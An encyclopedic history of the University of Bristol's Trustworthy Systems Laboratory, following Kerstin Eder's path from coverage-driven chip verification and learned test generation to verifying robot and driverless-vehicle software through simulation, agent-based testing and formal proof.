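# The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory at the University of Bristol: its history and Kerstin Eder's path from chip verification to robots

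## Chip verification and Kerstin Eder's early career, to 2010

The Trustworthy Systems Laboratory is a computer science research group at the University of Bristol, headed by Kerstin Eder. It studies how to show that a computing system deserves trust. According to the university's *About* page for the group, that confidence can come from simple design, insight into how a system makes its decisions, and proof combined with simulation and testing. Much of the group's method comes from the older field of chip verification, the checking of microchips before manufacture, where Eder worked for years before she turned to robots.

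### Why engineers check a chip before anyone makes it

A chip maker mostly cannot repair a fault by sending out a new version, as a software company can, because the circuit is fixed in silicon. In *Introduction to Design Verification*, a lecture for Bristol undergraduates, Eder says that a "respin" (a corrected design and a new production run) costs hundreds of thousands of pounds and causes a delay of at least six to eight weeks, which can also lose the company sales. A fault that customers find first costs far more. Her example is the division error in Intel's Pentium processor, which led to a recall in the 1990s.

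Engineers look for mistakes in a chip's design before the chip is made. Designers write code in a hardware description language to specify what every register and signal does at each tick of the clock, and a simulator runs that code. Verification means checking that the design meets its specification. Validation means checking that the chip does what people need in the environment where they will use it. Chip makers also use "test" in a narrow sense, for checking that the factory built each chip as designed, but verification engineers also call every input sequence they simulate a test.

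Eder tells students that verification can take up to 70% of the design effort, and that some companies employ two verification engineers for every designer. Even so, engineers can't test every case. In another lecture, *Functional Formal Verification*, she gives the example of a processor with 500 inputs and 20,000 one-bit storage cells. Two hundred computers running for a week can simulate about 70 billion (2^36) of its clock cycles, but there are 2^20,500 possible combinations of input and stored state. Engineers therefore have to choose which tests to run, and they need a way to judge whether they chose well.

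### The coverage-driven loop

The chip industry's usual approach is coverage-driven verification. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests have exercised. Engineers set coverage goals in advance, then use the measured coverage to decide which tests to add.

The loop starts with a plan, for which engineers read the specification and list the situations that the tests must reach. Some goals concern the code itself, such as running every line or branch at least once, and tools count these automatically. But most functional requirements do not map easily onto lines of code, as Eder points out in *Coverage Part II*, so engineers also define goals by hand. They pick a few attributes of a situation, list the values each can take, and form every combination of those values.

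*Towards Automating Simulation-Based Design Verification Using ILP*, a 2006 paper that Eder wrote with her Bristol colleagues Peter Flach and Hsiou-Wen Hsueh, gives a small example. The situation of interest is an instruction that has to wait for data. It can wait at any of four processing units, either of its two source registers may lack a value, and the instruction that will supply the value can be in any of five slots of a buffer. That makes 4 × 2 × 5 = 40 combinations. The processor's design rules out half of them, and the remaining 20 are the goals.

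Next, the engineers build a testbench, the software around the design that generates test inputs, applies them, checks behaviour and records coverage. Its generator writes short random programs within constraints. Some constraints keep the programs valid by requiring loops to end and memory addresses to exist. Others, which engineers call directives or biases, steer the generator towards interesting cases. For example, a bias towards reusing the same register in neighbouring instructions should produce more instructions that wait for one another.

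The simulator then runs each program on the design while the testbench checks the results. Some of these checks are assertions, which are statements about correct behaviour. For a queue, one assertion might be that the "empty" and "full" signals are never on at the same time. Without such checks, coverage would mean little, because a test could reach a faulty situation without anyone noticing.

In the last step, a coverage tool reports which goals the tests have hit, how often, and which they have missed. Engineers adjust the directives to target the missed goals and repeat the process. When that stops working, they write individual tests by hand. The project reaches coverage closure when the tests have hit every goal.

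Those final gaps dominate the cost, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 situations, all equally likely, and each random test hits exactly one. When *k* situations remain, the next test has a chance of *k*/1,000 of hitting a new one, so the average wait is 1,000/*k* tests. With 100 left, the wait is 10 tests. For the very last situation it is 1,000. Adding up the waits gives

- for the first 900 situations: 1,000 × (1/1,000 + 1/999 + … + 1/101) ≈ 2,300 tests
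- for the last 100: 1,000 × (1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/1) ≈ 5,200 tests

A team at 90% coverage has run less than a third of the tests it will need.

Real situations are not equally likely, which makes the last goals even harder to reach. In the waiting-instruction example, 1.6% of random tests hit the most common goals and 0.06%, about one in 1,700, hit the rarest. Eder and colleagues wrote that in industrial projects, biased random tests reach up to 90% of the goals, and that closing the remaining 10% by hand can take as much as 90% of a team's time and resources. These figures are upper bounds based on experience, not survey results. Eder's research in this period aimed to reduce that manual work.

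### What proof can and cannot replace

Formal verification can prove that a bug is absent, which simulation cannot do because it only samples the possible inputs. In property checking, the form of formal verification that chip companies use most, an engineer writes a property such as "if this condition holds, then that must follow", along with constraints on the inputs the design's surroundings can supply. A program then either proves that the property holds for every permitted sequence of inputs or produces a counterexample.

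Size is an obstacle, since even a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. Property checkers analyse huge sets of states at once rather than one by one, but they still can't handle a whole processor. Engineers therefore apply them to small, critical parts, such as the protocols that units use to share memory.

Eder also points out that a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to write, and holds only under the stated constraints. The most common mistake, she warns, is to restrict the inputs so much that the property becomes trivially true. If the inputs are constrained too little, the checker reports failures that could never happen. She advises combining methods, choosing the one that gives the best return at each level of the design. Assertions make this easier because an engineer can check the same assertion in simulation or with a property checker.

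### From computational logic to the chip industry

Eder, who comes from Zwickau and Dresden in Germany, came to this field through logic. A University of York biography lists a degree in informatics, a master's in artificial intelligence and a doctorate in computational logic. Her master's thesis, dated 1994 in the University of Bristol's research portal, was on meta-programming, which means writing programs that work on other programs. Her 1998 Bristol PhD, supervised by John Lloyd, was on how to implement his programming language Escher. In *Programming in an Integrated Functional and Logic Language*, Lloyd (1999) describes Escher as a general-purpose declarative language, meaning that the programmer states what is true of the answer and the computer works out most of the steps. It combines two older styles of programming, one based on mathematical functions and the other on logical statements.

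She also gained experience of verifying complex designs at semiconductor companies and at companies that sell chip-design software, though the York biography gives no names or dates. Her teaching followed industrial practice closely. In 2002 she brought design verification into Bristol's computer science degree. *University leads in design verification training* (2008), on the trade site Electronicstalk, called Bristol the first and still the only British university to train computer science undergraduates in the skills of professional verification engineers. The article was a product story for Cadence Design Systems, whose software the students used, so "only" should be read with some caution. It reasonably justifies teaching verification to programmers on the grounds that a testbench is a large piece of software and writing one takes software engineering.

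The area around Bristol had a dense cluster of chip design companies that wanted such people. In 2006 Eder set up a master's programme in advanced microelectronic systems engineering with a consortium of these companies. She directed the programme until 2010, according to *Homepage of Kerstin I. Eder*. Phyworks, a company that later supported the programme, offered internships to students and placements to academic staff. Its chief executive, Stephen King, said in Electronic Specifier's *Phyworks joins Academic Network of Cadence Europe* (2008) that five years earlier the firm would not necessarily have considered new graduates. It had wanted engineers with eight to ten years' experience, he said, but could no longer find enough of them.

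In 2007 the Royal Academy of Engineering gave Eder an "Excellence in Engineering" prize. Cadence founded a network of European universities the same year, and accounts of Bristol's role in it differ. In October, Electronic Design's *Cadence Forms Knowledge Exchange Network In Europe* (2007) reported that the University of Heidelberg was leading on high-level verification and that Bristol still planned to join. The following April, Electronicstalk reported that Cadence had chosen Bristol to head the whole network in Europe. Eder describes Bristol more narrowly as the lead university for advanced verification methodology since 2007, which fits better with a network in which each leading university had its own speciality.

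### Learning test rules from data

In her 2006 paper with Flach and Hsueh, Eder applied her training in logic to the last 10% of coverage. The paper was about coverage-directed test generation, which automates the step from measured coverage to new tests. An engineer who studies a coverage report and adjusts the directives is guessing how the directives affect coverage. The three researchers wanted a program to learn that relation from the tests already run.

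They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for general rules that fit a set of examples and background facts, all written as logical statements. An automatic procedure translated each random test into statements such as "instruction 2 follows instruction 1" and "instruction 1 writes to register 4". Another 161 relations provided the background, such as what it means for one instruction to reuse the register that the previous one wrote to. A learning program called Progol then searched for the rules. One of them, put into English, was that the test must contain an arithmetic or logic instruction whose first source register is the one the preceding instruction wrote to. An engineer can read such a rule and judge whether it makes sense, and the generator can use it directly as an instruction for producing tests.

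The design was a small teaching processor, with the 20 goals described above. Of 500 random tests, 57 hit a goal, and together they covered 15 of the 20. Progol found rules for 12 of those 15 goals. The other three had only one example each, too few to generalise from. Eder and her colleagues then generated new tests from the rules. For seven goals, the new tests hit the goal more than eight times as often as random tests did. For two goals they did worse than random tests, because the examples reached the same situation by quite different paths and no single rule fitted them.

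That exercise only reached goals that the random tests had already hit. The main problem was the five goals that no test had hit, because there were no examples to learn from. For each of these, the researchers collected tests that had hit goals sharing either two of its three attributes or just one, learned rules from those tests, and combined the rules. Grouping by one shared attribute worked better for the missing goals, perhaps because it supplied more examples. Random tests hit the rarest goal 0.06% of the time, compared with 1.86% for tests made from the learned rules.

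Full coverage took 608 tests with the looser grouping and 867 with the tighter one, including the initial 500. Random generation alone took 3,914. Each figure seems to come from one run, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Random tests hit the rarest goal only once in 1,700 tests, and a luckier run could have finished much sooner. The researchers combined the rules into directives by hand, so the loop was not yet fully automatic. When they started the learning after 400 tests instead of 500, coverage rose much more slowly. They called the case study small and promised a larger trial on a processor of realistic size.

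### The FirePath study

A trial on an industrial processor followed, but with a different learning method. Charalambos Ioannides, a doctoral researcher at Bristol, carried it out with Eder and Geoff Barrett of the chip company Broadcom. They presented the work at a conference in Haifa in October 2010 and published it in *Feedback-based Coverage Directed Test Generation* (Ioannides, Barrett and Eder, 2011).

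Their subject was FirePath, a signal processor that Broadcom had been producing for eight years. It was used in telephone exchanges and, by the paper's estimate, handled about half of the world's DSL broadband connections. No one had found a logic bug in a deployed FirePath. That record depended on a constrained-random generator called FireDrill and on hand-written bias files, which engineers had to extend each time the processor gained a feature. The verification engineers spent most of their time writing coverage goals, analysing results and directing tests at the gaps in coverage.

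The trial used MicroGP, a tool from the Polytechnic University of Turin that evolves test programs. It starts with a population of programs and makes new ones by combining two of them or randomly altering one. A simulator runs the new programs and measures the coverage each achieves. MicroGP then ranks old and new programs together, keeps the best and repeats the process. Its developers had reported that, on smaller processors, it produced shorter tests with higher coverage than random generation did. Eder and colleagues had already pointed out in 2006 that its main limitation was aiming at code coverage, when the functional goals that engineers define by hand are far harder to meet.

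To adapt MicroGP to FirePath, the team used a database of more than 700 operations to build a library of 2,635 legal pairings, from which MicroGP assembled its programs. FireDrill then turned each program into a valid, executable test by filling in branches and memory addresses.

Ioannides and colleagues compared tests from three sources. The first was MicroGP used as its developers intended, with 100 rounds of evolution. The second was MicroGP with evolution switched off, so that it picked instructions from the library at random. The third was FireDrill alone, without the engineers' usual hand-written biases. To keep the comparison fair, the team matched the number and length of the tests to those of the evolved runs. They measured three kinds of code coverage: expression coverage (how many of the possible outcomes of the logical expressions in the code occurred), branch coverage (which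 alternatives at each decision point ran) and toggle coverage (which signals switched between 0 and 1).

| Source of tests | Expression | Branch | Toggle | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroGP, evolved | 87.2–88.1% | 62.1–67.5% | 94.1–94.4% | 72–96 hours |
| MicroGP, random | 88.0% | 92.8–94.5% | 95.0–95.5% | about 24 hours |
| FireDrill alone | 85.4–86.6% | 58.7–70.7% | 89.2–91.5% | 4–5 hours |

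The percentages are averages for the single best test from each of ten runs. The ranges span three versions of the experiment, which differed in whether MicroGP preferred the newest, the longest or the shortest of equally good tests.

The evolved programs did worse than the random baseline, by about 30 percentage points on branch coverage. The team found blocks of repeated code in them, and each program used only a small fraction of the 2,635 pairings. MicroGP had found a few useful sequences early and copied them, and since it kept only the best programs from each round, the population soon consisted of closely related programs. MicroGP also adjusts its own mutation rate, and it made the problem worse by lowering the rate when only more variety could have helped. Improvement stopped at about the 35th round of 100. Passing the programs through FireDrill also made improvement harder, because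 the test that ran differed somewhat from the program MicroGP had bred, which made it less clear how a change affected coverage.

Most of the branches that the evolved tests missed were not difficult to reach. Many depended on a single signal or register, so a more varied program would probably have covered them by chance.

Evolution looks better when the goal is a set of tests instead of a single one. Engineers rerun a set of tests, called a regression suite, after each change to the design, so a short suite saves time. With tests combined into suites, all three sources reached 98 or 99% branch coverage. The evolved suites needed 11 to 20 tests, against 39 to 72 for FireDrill and 20 to 126 for random MicroGP. This advantage is less certain than the test counts suggest, because the figures come from one run of each version and fewer tests did not always mean fewer instructions. In one of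 the three versions, the evolved suite had 16 tests and about 117,000 instructions, while the random suite had 20 tests and about 67,000.

Setting all this up took five person-months of full-time work, plus one month for a first round of experiments and another for the results in the paper. The team expected a second project at Broadcom to take less than a month, since they would only have to rebuild the instruction library. Running MicroGP required no knowledge of evolutionary algorithms, but working out why it had stalled required some.

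The results support building a library of legal pairings and choosing from it at random. This approach beat FireDrill on every measure, although Ioannides and colleagues knew that FireDrill's default settings did not suit code coverage. The results seem to offer little support for evolving tests on a processor like FirePath. The study could not show which method finds more bugs because none of them found any, as one would expect in such a mature design. It also did not address the functional coverage goals that Broadcom's engineers were working towards. Ioannides and colleagues concluded that the best method would combine random and evolutionary generation. They proposed keeping only the best program from each round and filling the other places with random variations on it.

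Two weeks after the Haifa conference, Eder gave a talk at IMDEA Software, a research institute in Madrid, about the Bristol group's work. The talk's abstract, *Research in Design Automation and Verification at CS in Bristol* (Eder, 2010), lists the Broadcom project and two newer projects, one on power-aware design at the chip company XMOS and the other on verifying robots that assist people.

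## From chips to robots, 2010 to 2016

The XMOS project in Eder's Madrid talk was part of a secondment that the Royal Academy of Engineering sponsored from October 2010 to September 2011. She worked with XMOS engineers on saving power at every level, from the silicon to the software. In January 2011 she applied for funding for workshops on energy-aware computing, and the series was still running in 2015. She also worked on ENTRA, an EU-funded project on analysis methods that help engineers build energy-efficient embedded systems, the computers inside other devices.

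In November 2011 Eder successfully applied for three more workshops, this time on safe and trustworthy assistive robots. She already led research on verification and validation for robot safety at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, which the University of Bristol runs with the University of the West of England. Two grants from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, then paid for most of the work described below. One funded RIVERAS (Robust Integrated Verification of Autonomous Systems), a five-year project on specifications that allow for uncertainty and on controllers that adapt.

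The other was for Trustworthy Robotic Assistants, the £1.2 million project announced on Eder's homepage and confirmed by RoboticsTomorrow's *New EPSRC Funded £1.2 Million Assignment on Human-Robot Interaction* (2013). Eder was principal investigator at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The other academic partners were the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire, and Liverpool lists the British Automation and Robot Association and RU Robots among the industrial partners. The University of Hertfordshire's *Trustworthy Robotic Assistants* puts the university's share at £375,541 and dates the project from December 2012 to May 2016. The partners planned to combine formal verification, simulation-based testing and evaluation by users.

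### What carries over from chips

Factories have mostly kept people safe from robots by keeping them apart or by limiting the robot's speed and force. A robot that hands things to people can't be fenced off from them, so safety depends much more on its software. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, argued that the chip industry's methods suit this software because a robot's program, much like a chip, consists of many modules that run at the same time and exchange messages. The chip industry's coverage measures apply to robots almost unchanged. Researchers at the University of York had independently proposed "situation coverage" for robots, which is close to the combinations of attributes that chip engineers already counted.

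The tools don't transfer as well from chips to robots. Chip design languages come with mature tools for systematic checking, but robot programmers mostly write Python or C++, and the Bristol team knew of no practical verification tool for either. The team therefore had to build much of its own testbench.

A robot's inputs also come from people and its surroundings, through sensors. Random numbers sent straight to the code could easily describe something impossible, such as a person pulling on an object the robot hasn't picked up. The tests therefore have to control a simulated person and let the simulated sensors respond. That person must behave believably, doing things in a sensible order but sometimes losing interest or looking away.

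### The robot testbench

The team worked on a task in which BERT2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, hands an object to a person. The person signals the robot to start. BERT2 picks up the object, holds it out and says it is ready, and the person replies that they are too. The robot then uses its sensors to check whether the person is looking at the object (gaze), is pulling on it (pressure) and has a hand on it (location). It should let go only if all three checks pass.

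A Python program of about 200 statements controlled the task. It ran on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. The team connected it to Gazebo, which simulates physical objects and forces. This let them test the robot's actual code instead of a simplified version.

The test generator first produces an abstract test, a sequence of actions such as "activate the robot, wait for its announcement, say you are ready, look at the object". It then makes the test concrete by choosing random values, within permitted ranges, for details such as the angle of the head or the length of a pause.

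The driver turns each action into signals to the robot and movements of the simulated person, who consists of a floating head and hand. It runs alongside the robot's code and can wait for the robot to respond before continuing.

The checker is a set of assertion monitors, small programs that each check what happens after a triggering event. One starts when all three sensor results are positive and passes if the robot releases the object within three seconds. Another starts whenever the robot closes its hand and fails if the person's hand is within five centimetres. The coverage collector records which lines of code ran and which monitors each test triggered.

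Araiza-Illan and colleagues compared three ways of generating tests. They made 100 tests from random sequences of actions and another 100 with the constraint that the person activate the robot at the start. They made four more with model checking, a form of formal verification in which a program explores every state of a model. Their model consisted of timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks attached. They used the model checker UPPAAL to find out whether, for example, the robot could reach the state in which it releases the object. UPPAAL produced a path to that state, and they used the person's part of the path as the test.

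Those four tests triggered all five monitors. In the 200 random tests, the robot never released the object because the person never did everything in the right order. The comparison favours the four model-based tests, since the team had derived them from the same requirements that most of the monitors checked. In two of each hundred random tests, the person activated the robot so late that the simulation ended before one of the monitors could produce a verdict. The model-based tests did not reveal this problem.

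### Generating tests with agents

Model checking requires someone to build the automata and write each question in formal logic. In *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) proposed an alternative based on belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent is a program that chooses actions from its beliefs about the world, its goals and its current plans. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human reasoning. The agent carries out a plan when its beliefs meet the condition attached to that plan.

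Their test case was a longer task, in which a person assembles a table and asks BERT2 for the four legs one at a time. One agent stood for the person, one for the sensors and one for the robot's code. A fourth, the "meta" agent, controlled the others by giving them beliefs. A run goes roughly like this:

1. The meta agent gives the person agent the belief that it should ask for a leg.
2. That belief triggers the person agent's plan for asking, which sends the robot agent the belief that someone wants a leg.
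3. The robot agent stops waiting and starts its plan for grabbing one.
4. Further beliefs determine whether the person looks, pulls and reaches correctly, or gets bored and gives up.
5. The software records the plans that the agents carried out. The person's actions become an abstract test, and the generator fills in the values as before.

Each action follows from the agents' beliefs and plans, so no one has to write out the whole sequence. Choosing the beliefs is hard, though. The model had 38 of them, which gives 2^38 possible sets, or about 275 billion, and most lead to dull tests in which the handover fails early.

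Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, tried choosing the sets of beliefs by hand, at random and by reinforcement learning. The learning program added beliefs one at a time and measured how many of the agents' plans the run covered. It gained 100 points for the best coverage and lost 100 for poor coverage, and it gradually made high-scoring choices more often. This took about three hours. The method is another form of the coverage-directed test generation that Eder had studied on processors.

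All three methods reached the highest code coverage possible in the simulation. The paper concludes that the learned tests "clearly" outperform existing approaches, but its results are more mixed. Learning saved labour but did not beat an engineer who knew the task. The monitor for releasing a leg to a person who was ready was triggered in 91 of 138 tests from hand-picked beliefs, compared with 24 of 134 learned tests, 7 of 100 from random beliefs and 1 of 100 from random actions without agents.

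Random actions also exposed a serious hazard most often. The robot closed its hand too near the person's in 20 of the 100 random tests, compared with 12 of the 138 hand-picked tests and 11 of the 134 learned ones. Perhaps a simulated person who ignores the procedure is more likely to have a hand in the wrong place. If so, believable behaviour alone isn't enough for safety testing.

### Agents against timed automata

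Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016), in *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, then compared agents with model checking of timed automata, using random sequences as a baseline. They ran 160 tests per method on the table task and 50 on a second case, in which a mobile robot called TIAGo looked after a person with limited mobility by bringing food, clearing the table and checking the fridge door and the taps. A small dog also lived in the flat, and the robot was supposed to stop if anything came within 20 centimetres of it.

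Tests from agents covered 92% of the code for the table task and 86% for home care, which the researchers judged better than the results from the other two methods. The researchers also sorted the possible combinations of human and robot behaviour in the table task into 14 groups. Tests from agents and automata reached all 14, while random sequences missed three, all involving requests for three or four legs.

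The next table gives the number of tests in which the robot broke each requirement that any method found it breaking.

| Requirement | Random | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Table assembly (160 tests per method)** | | | |
| Decide in time whether to release the leg | 4 | 50 | 16 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | 0 | 0 | 2 |
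| Don't close the hand near the person | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| **Home care (50 tests per method)** | | | |
| Bring food taken from the fridge to the table | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Wait at the recharging station when idle | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Stay below 0.25 metres per second | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Don't stand still elsewhere for long | 36 | 46 | 38 |

Araiza-Illan and colleagues concluded that agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only agents exposed a breach of the third requirement. That conclusion rests on two tests out of 160. Automata produced more failing tests for six of the eight requirements, and random sequences again did best on the closing hand. Many failing tests can also come from a single bug. Most of the home-care failures happened because the robot hit the dog, fell over and couldn't get up. All three methods exposed that problem, as well as the lack of any code to enforce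 the speed limit.

The case for agents is stronger on development effort. The table model took about 6 hours to build with agents and 10.5 with automata, and the home-care model took about 3 hours with agents and 5.5 with automata. The agent models were also shorter, at 348 lines against 725 for the table task and 131 against 722 for home care. For the table task, the researchers also had to write 91 logical properties by hand before UPPAAL could produce its tests. Once the model existed, UPPAAL was often faster, but its time per test varied from a thousandth of a second to 33 seconds, while each agent run took a fixed 5 seconds. The comparison rests on one set of figures for each of two small programs of about 265 lines, and the team said the results needed to be confirmed on industrial-sized code. The group later used agents to test driverless vehicles.

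### Proof for navigation and control

Simulation can miss rare programming errors, so Eder also worked on proving properties of robot code. From 2012 she and Piotr Trojanek rewrote three well-known navigation algorithms in SPARK, a strictly typed language used mainly where failures endanger people. Trojanek and Eder (2014) point out in *Verification and testing of mobile robot navigation algorithms* that even widely used navigation code lacked proofs of correctness or credible reports of test coverage.

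SPARK's tools list a program's proof obligations, which are statements that must be true for the program to be free of certain errors. For example, a division produces the obligation that the divisor is never zero. In a later talk, *Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, Eder reported that the tools proved 97% of the obligations with no human help. Rewriting the programs revealed bugs in the originals, and the new versions ran about as fast. The main aim was to rule out run-time errors, which make a program crash or produce garbage. A program without them can still steer a robot to the wrong place if its algorithm is wrong.

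Engineers can also introduce errors before anyone writes code. They often design a controller as a block diagram in a tool called Simulink and generate the program from the diagram. In *Verification of Control Systems Implemented in Simulink with Assertion Checks*, Araiza-Illan, Eder and Richards (2015) showed how to check that such a diagram describes a stable controller, one that brings the system to rest instead of letting it swing ever more widely.

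In their example, the state *x* is a pair of numbers, and each time step multiplies it by a fixed matrix *M*. The usual way to prove stability is to find a quantity, rather like energy, that is positive except at rest and falls at every step. They used *V(x)* = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is another fixed matrix. In one step it falls by

*V(x)* − *V(Mx)* = *x*ᵀ(*P* − *M*ᵀ*PM*)*x*

The system is therefore stable if *x*ᵀ*Px* and the right-hand side are both positive for every *x* other than zero. Each condition depends only on fixed matrices, so one numerical calculation is enough to check it. The engineers also need to know that the blocks in the diagram compute this equation. Because *x* can take infinitely many values, the team translated the diagram automatically into logic and used a theorem prover to check this.

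They then put seven errors, such as a reversed sign or an extra block, into the diagram one at a time. Each error made at least one of the three checks fail. When they only simulated the system from two starting states and watched whether *V* stayed positive and fell, they missed three errors. None of those three made the controller unstable, but each meant that the diagram no longer matched the argument for the controller's stability.

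Simulating the three detailed checks also caught every error, so most of the improvement came from splitting the requirement into parts. Proof added certainty for all values of *x*, at least in exact arithmetic, since a real computer rounds its numbers. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because the prover runs out of time or memory. *Evaluating Model Checking Approaches to Verify Stability of Control Systems in Simulink* (2015), a follow-up, acknowledges that this does not help the engineer debug.

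This work also drew on chip verification. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Formal Verification of Control Systems Properties with Theorem Proving* (2014), describes assertion blocks for Simulink that are modelled on a standard library of hardware assertions. Like assertions for chips, each block can be used in both simulation and proof.

### Making the methods check one another

Model checking works only on a simplified model, simulation only samples the possibilities, and experiments with real people are realistic but slow, so few can be run. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, proposed checking the same requirement with all three and treating any disagreement between the results as a sign of a mistake. The mistake might be in a model, the translation of the requirement, or a tool.

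They tried this on the BERT2 handover and asked how often it succeeds. They set two thresholds, 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research prototype. At first the three methods disagreed:

- **Proof:** PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%.
- **Simulation:** 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the rest, the robot dropped the object.
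- **Experiment:** ten volunteers did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded.

When the team had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, it dropped the object three times, rather than the twenty the simulator had predicted. They replaced the simulator's placeholder values for weight, friction and joint strength with better estimates. They also added two faults seen in the experiments: the motion-tracking system sometimes lost the object, and some volunteers pulled too gently for the pressure sensor to detect. For the second fault, they lowered the minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the failure rate looked right. In 500 new simulations, 87.8% of handovers succeeded.

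The formal model had a less obvious flaw. It allowed the robot to keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds, so one bad reading hardly mattered, and putting in the measured failure rates still gave almost 100%. But those rates were per handover, not per reading. The team changed the model so that each sensor gave one result per handover, and then added dropped objects and a rare software crash. The final answer is a short multiplication:

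(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The four factors are the chances of avoiding a pressure error, a location error, a dropped object and a crash. The three methods now gave 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%. Webster and colleagues concluded that the robot met the 60% threshold but not the 95% one.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had adjusted both models to fit the experiment. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match overstates the simulator's accuracy. The agreement also doesn't make the 88% figure more precise. With 100 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, which still rules out the factory threshold.

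The disagreements were more informative because they exposed a wrong assumption in each model. The extra simulations also revealed the crash, which happened once in 500 runs and never in the experiments. It came from a failure to connect to the motion planner in time, which the robot's code couldn't handle. The team couldn't tell whether the crash would ever happen on the real robot, so they cautiously assumed it could.

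When the methods can't be reconciled, Webster and colleagues suggest reporting what all of them support. If the methods give 92%, 93% and 98%, for instance, the claim would be "at least 92%". This is safe only if the lowest figure isn't too optimistic.

They also checked seven other requirements but did not try to resolve the differences. The robot broke its starting speed limit in 20 of 98 real handovers and 63 of 500 simulated ones. (The paper's text says 78 of 98, but its table gives 78 as the number that passed.) PRISM could not check the speed limit because the model contained no speeds or distances.

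Most of the evidence also concerned cooperative users. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience with robots, and all ten practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, so no experiment with the real robot tested the requirement that it keep hold of the object if the person isn't ready. In the PRISM analysis this requirement always held, but the model included only a person who was always ready and sensors that never wrongly indicated readiness. Eder warns her students about a similar mistake, in which tight constraints make a property trivially true. In simulation the robot met the requirement in all 53 tests that triggered it, but in those tests the person was ready and a sensor had failed to detect it. The earlier tests with agents had included people who looked away or gave up, but only in simulation.

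## The founding of the laboratory and its first work on driverless vehicles

In June 2016 the university announced another project to try chip verification methods on other machines. This one would apply them to the software of cyber-physical systems, such as robots, drones and cars, in which programs control moving parts. Test and Verification Solutions (T&VS), a software-testing company, led the project, and Thales, Dyson and SCISYS supplied real cases. The university's announcement, *Cyber physical systems*, lists Eder as Reader in Design Automation and Verification and leader of a research theme at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. It does not mention a Trustworthy Systems Laboratory, but by 2019 Eder was a professor and led a laboratory of that name.

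### Dating the laboratory

No dated announcement of the founding has come to light, so the range of 2016 to 2019 rests on indirect evidence. A 2021 entry in the University of Bristol's *Seminar Series* describes a visiting doctoral student from Brazil as having worked with the lab since 2017. Because the entry dates from four years later, it may use the lab's name for a collaboration that began before the lab did.

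The lab's home page lists TeamPlay, CAPRI and ROBOPILOT as projects already under way. TeamPlay, which studied the time, energy and security of parallel software, began in January 2018, according to the University of Bristol's *TeamPlay*. If the home page dates from the lab's launch, the lab opened around when TeamPlay began or a little later, but someone could have added the projects to the page afterwards.

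The firm evidence of the lab's existence comes from 2019. The University of York biography that names Eder as its leader appears alongside others that mention events from April 2019, and by that December the lab was publishing code under the account name "TSL-UOB". The lab was therefore most likely founded in 2017 or 2018.

### What the founders set out to do

People can gain and lose trust many times, but the University of Bristol says on the lab's home page that "trustworthiness should be demonstrable". Trust is an attitude that people can hold for bad reasons, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system, so engineers can collect evidence for it. The founding statement also explains why simple design and transparency, two of its three sources of confidence, make verification and validation easier.

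A simpler chip is easier to test because every one-bit storage cell that a designer leaves out halves the number of states the stored bits can form. Predictability helps in a similar way. An analyst can add up how long a program will run if each instruction always takes the same time, but has to consider what the processor did earlier if that affects the timing.

Transparency matters most for machine learning. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, so engineers cannot read its code to find out why it decided to brake. An explanation of the decision would give them a claim to reason about and test. The University of Bristol writes only that explanations "could" make this possible, and an inaccurate explanation would mislead anyone who relied on it.

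The statement also proposes that software agents could be used in testing to imitate the intelligent behaviour that a machine meets in the real world. It calls for help from psychologists and lawyers, since engineers need to know how people behave and what the law requires.

### The core staff and their place in the university

David May, one of Eder's three core colleagues, was the chief architect of the transputer, which Inmos developed as the first microcomputer for running many processes at once. He also created its programming language, occam, and Inmos used formal methods to verify one version of the chip. According to Hubbub's *Webinar Series*, May came to Bristol in 1995 as head of computer science and co-founded XMOS in 2005. Eder later spent her secondment at XMOS.

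Peter Flach brought expertise in machine learning. He had worked with Eder on the 2006 study that used machine learning to derive readable rules for testing a processor, an early example of the transparency the founders wanted. Steven Ramsay works on programming languages and on proving properties of programs automatically.

The University of Bristol's *People* page also lists four research staff and four doctoral students. Both vehicle studies described below list two of the research staff, Greg Chance and Abanoub Ghobrial, as their first two authors. The page listed the same names in 2024 and 2026, so it is a poor guide to who worked there when.

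The University of Bristol's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, submitted for the 2021 national assessment of research, places "Trustworthy Systems", under Eder, in a group called Fundamentals of Computing. The group's other three domains are high-performance computing, algorithms and complexity, and programming languages. Flach is listed as head of the machine learning domain in a different group, so the lab's membership crosses the university's divisions. The submission does not present the lab as a separate unit, and it gives staff numbers and income only for whole groups.

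### CAPRI and ROBOPILOT

In an earlier project called VENTURER, Bristol researchers had built and tested the decision-making software for a driverless vehicle. Their job in CAPRI and ROBOPILOT was narrower. According to the Bristol Robotics Laboratory's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, staff from the two Bristol universities had to devise and run software to verify and validate the vehicles' decision-making, mostly in simulation.

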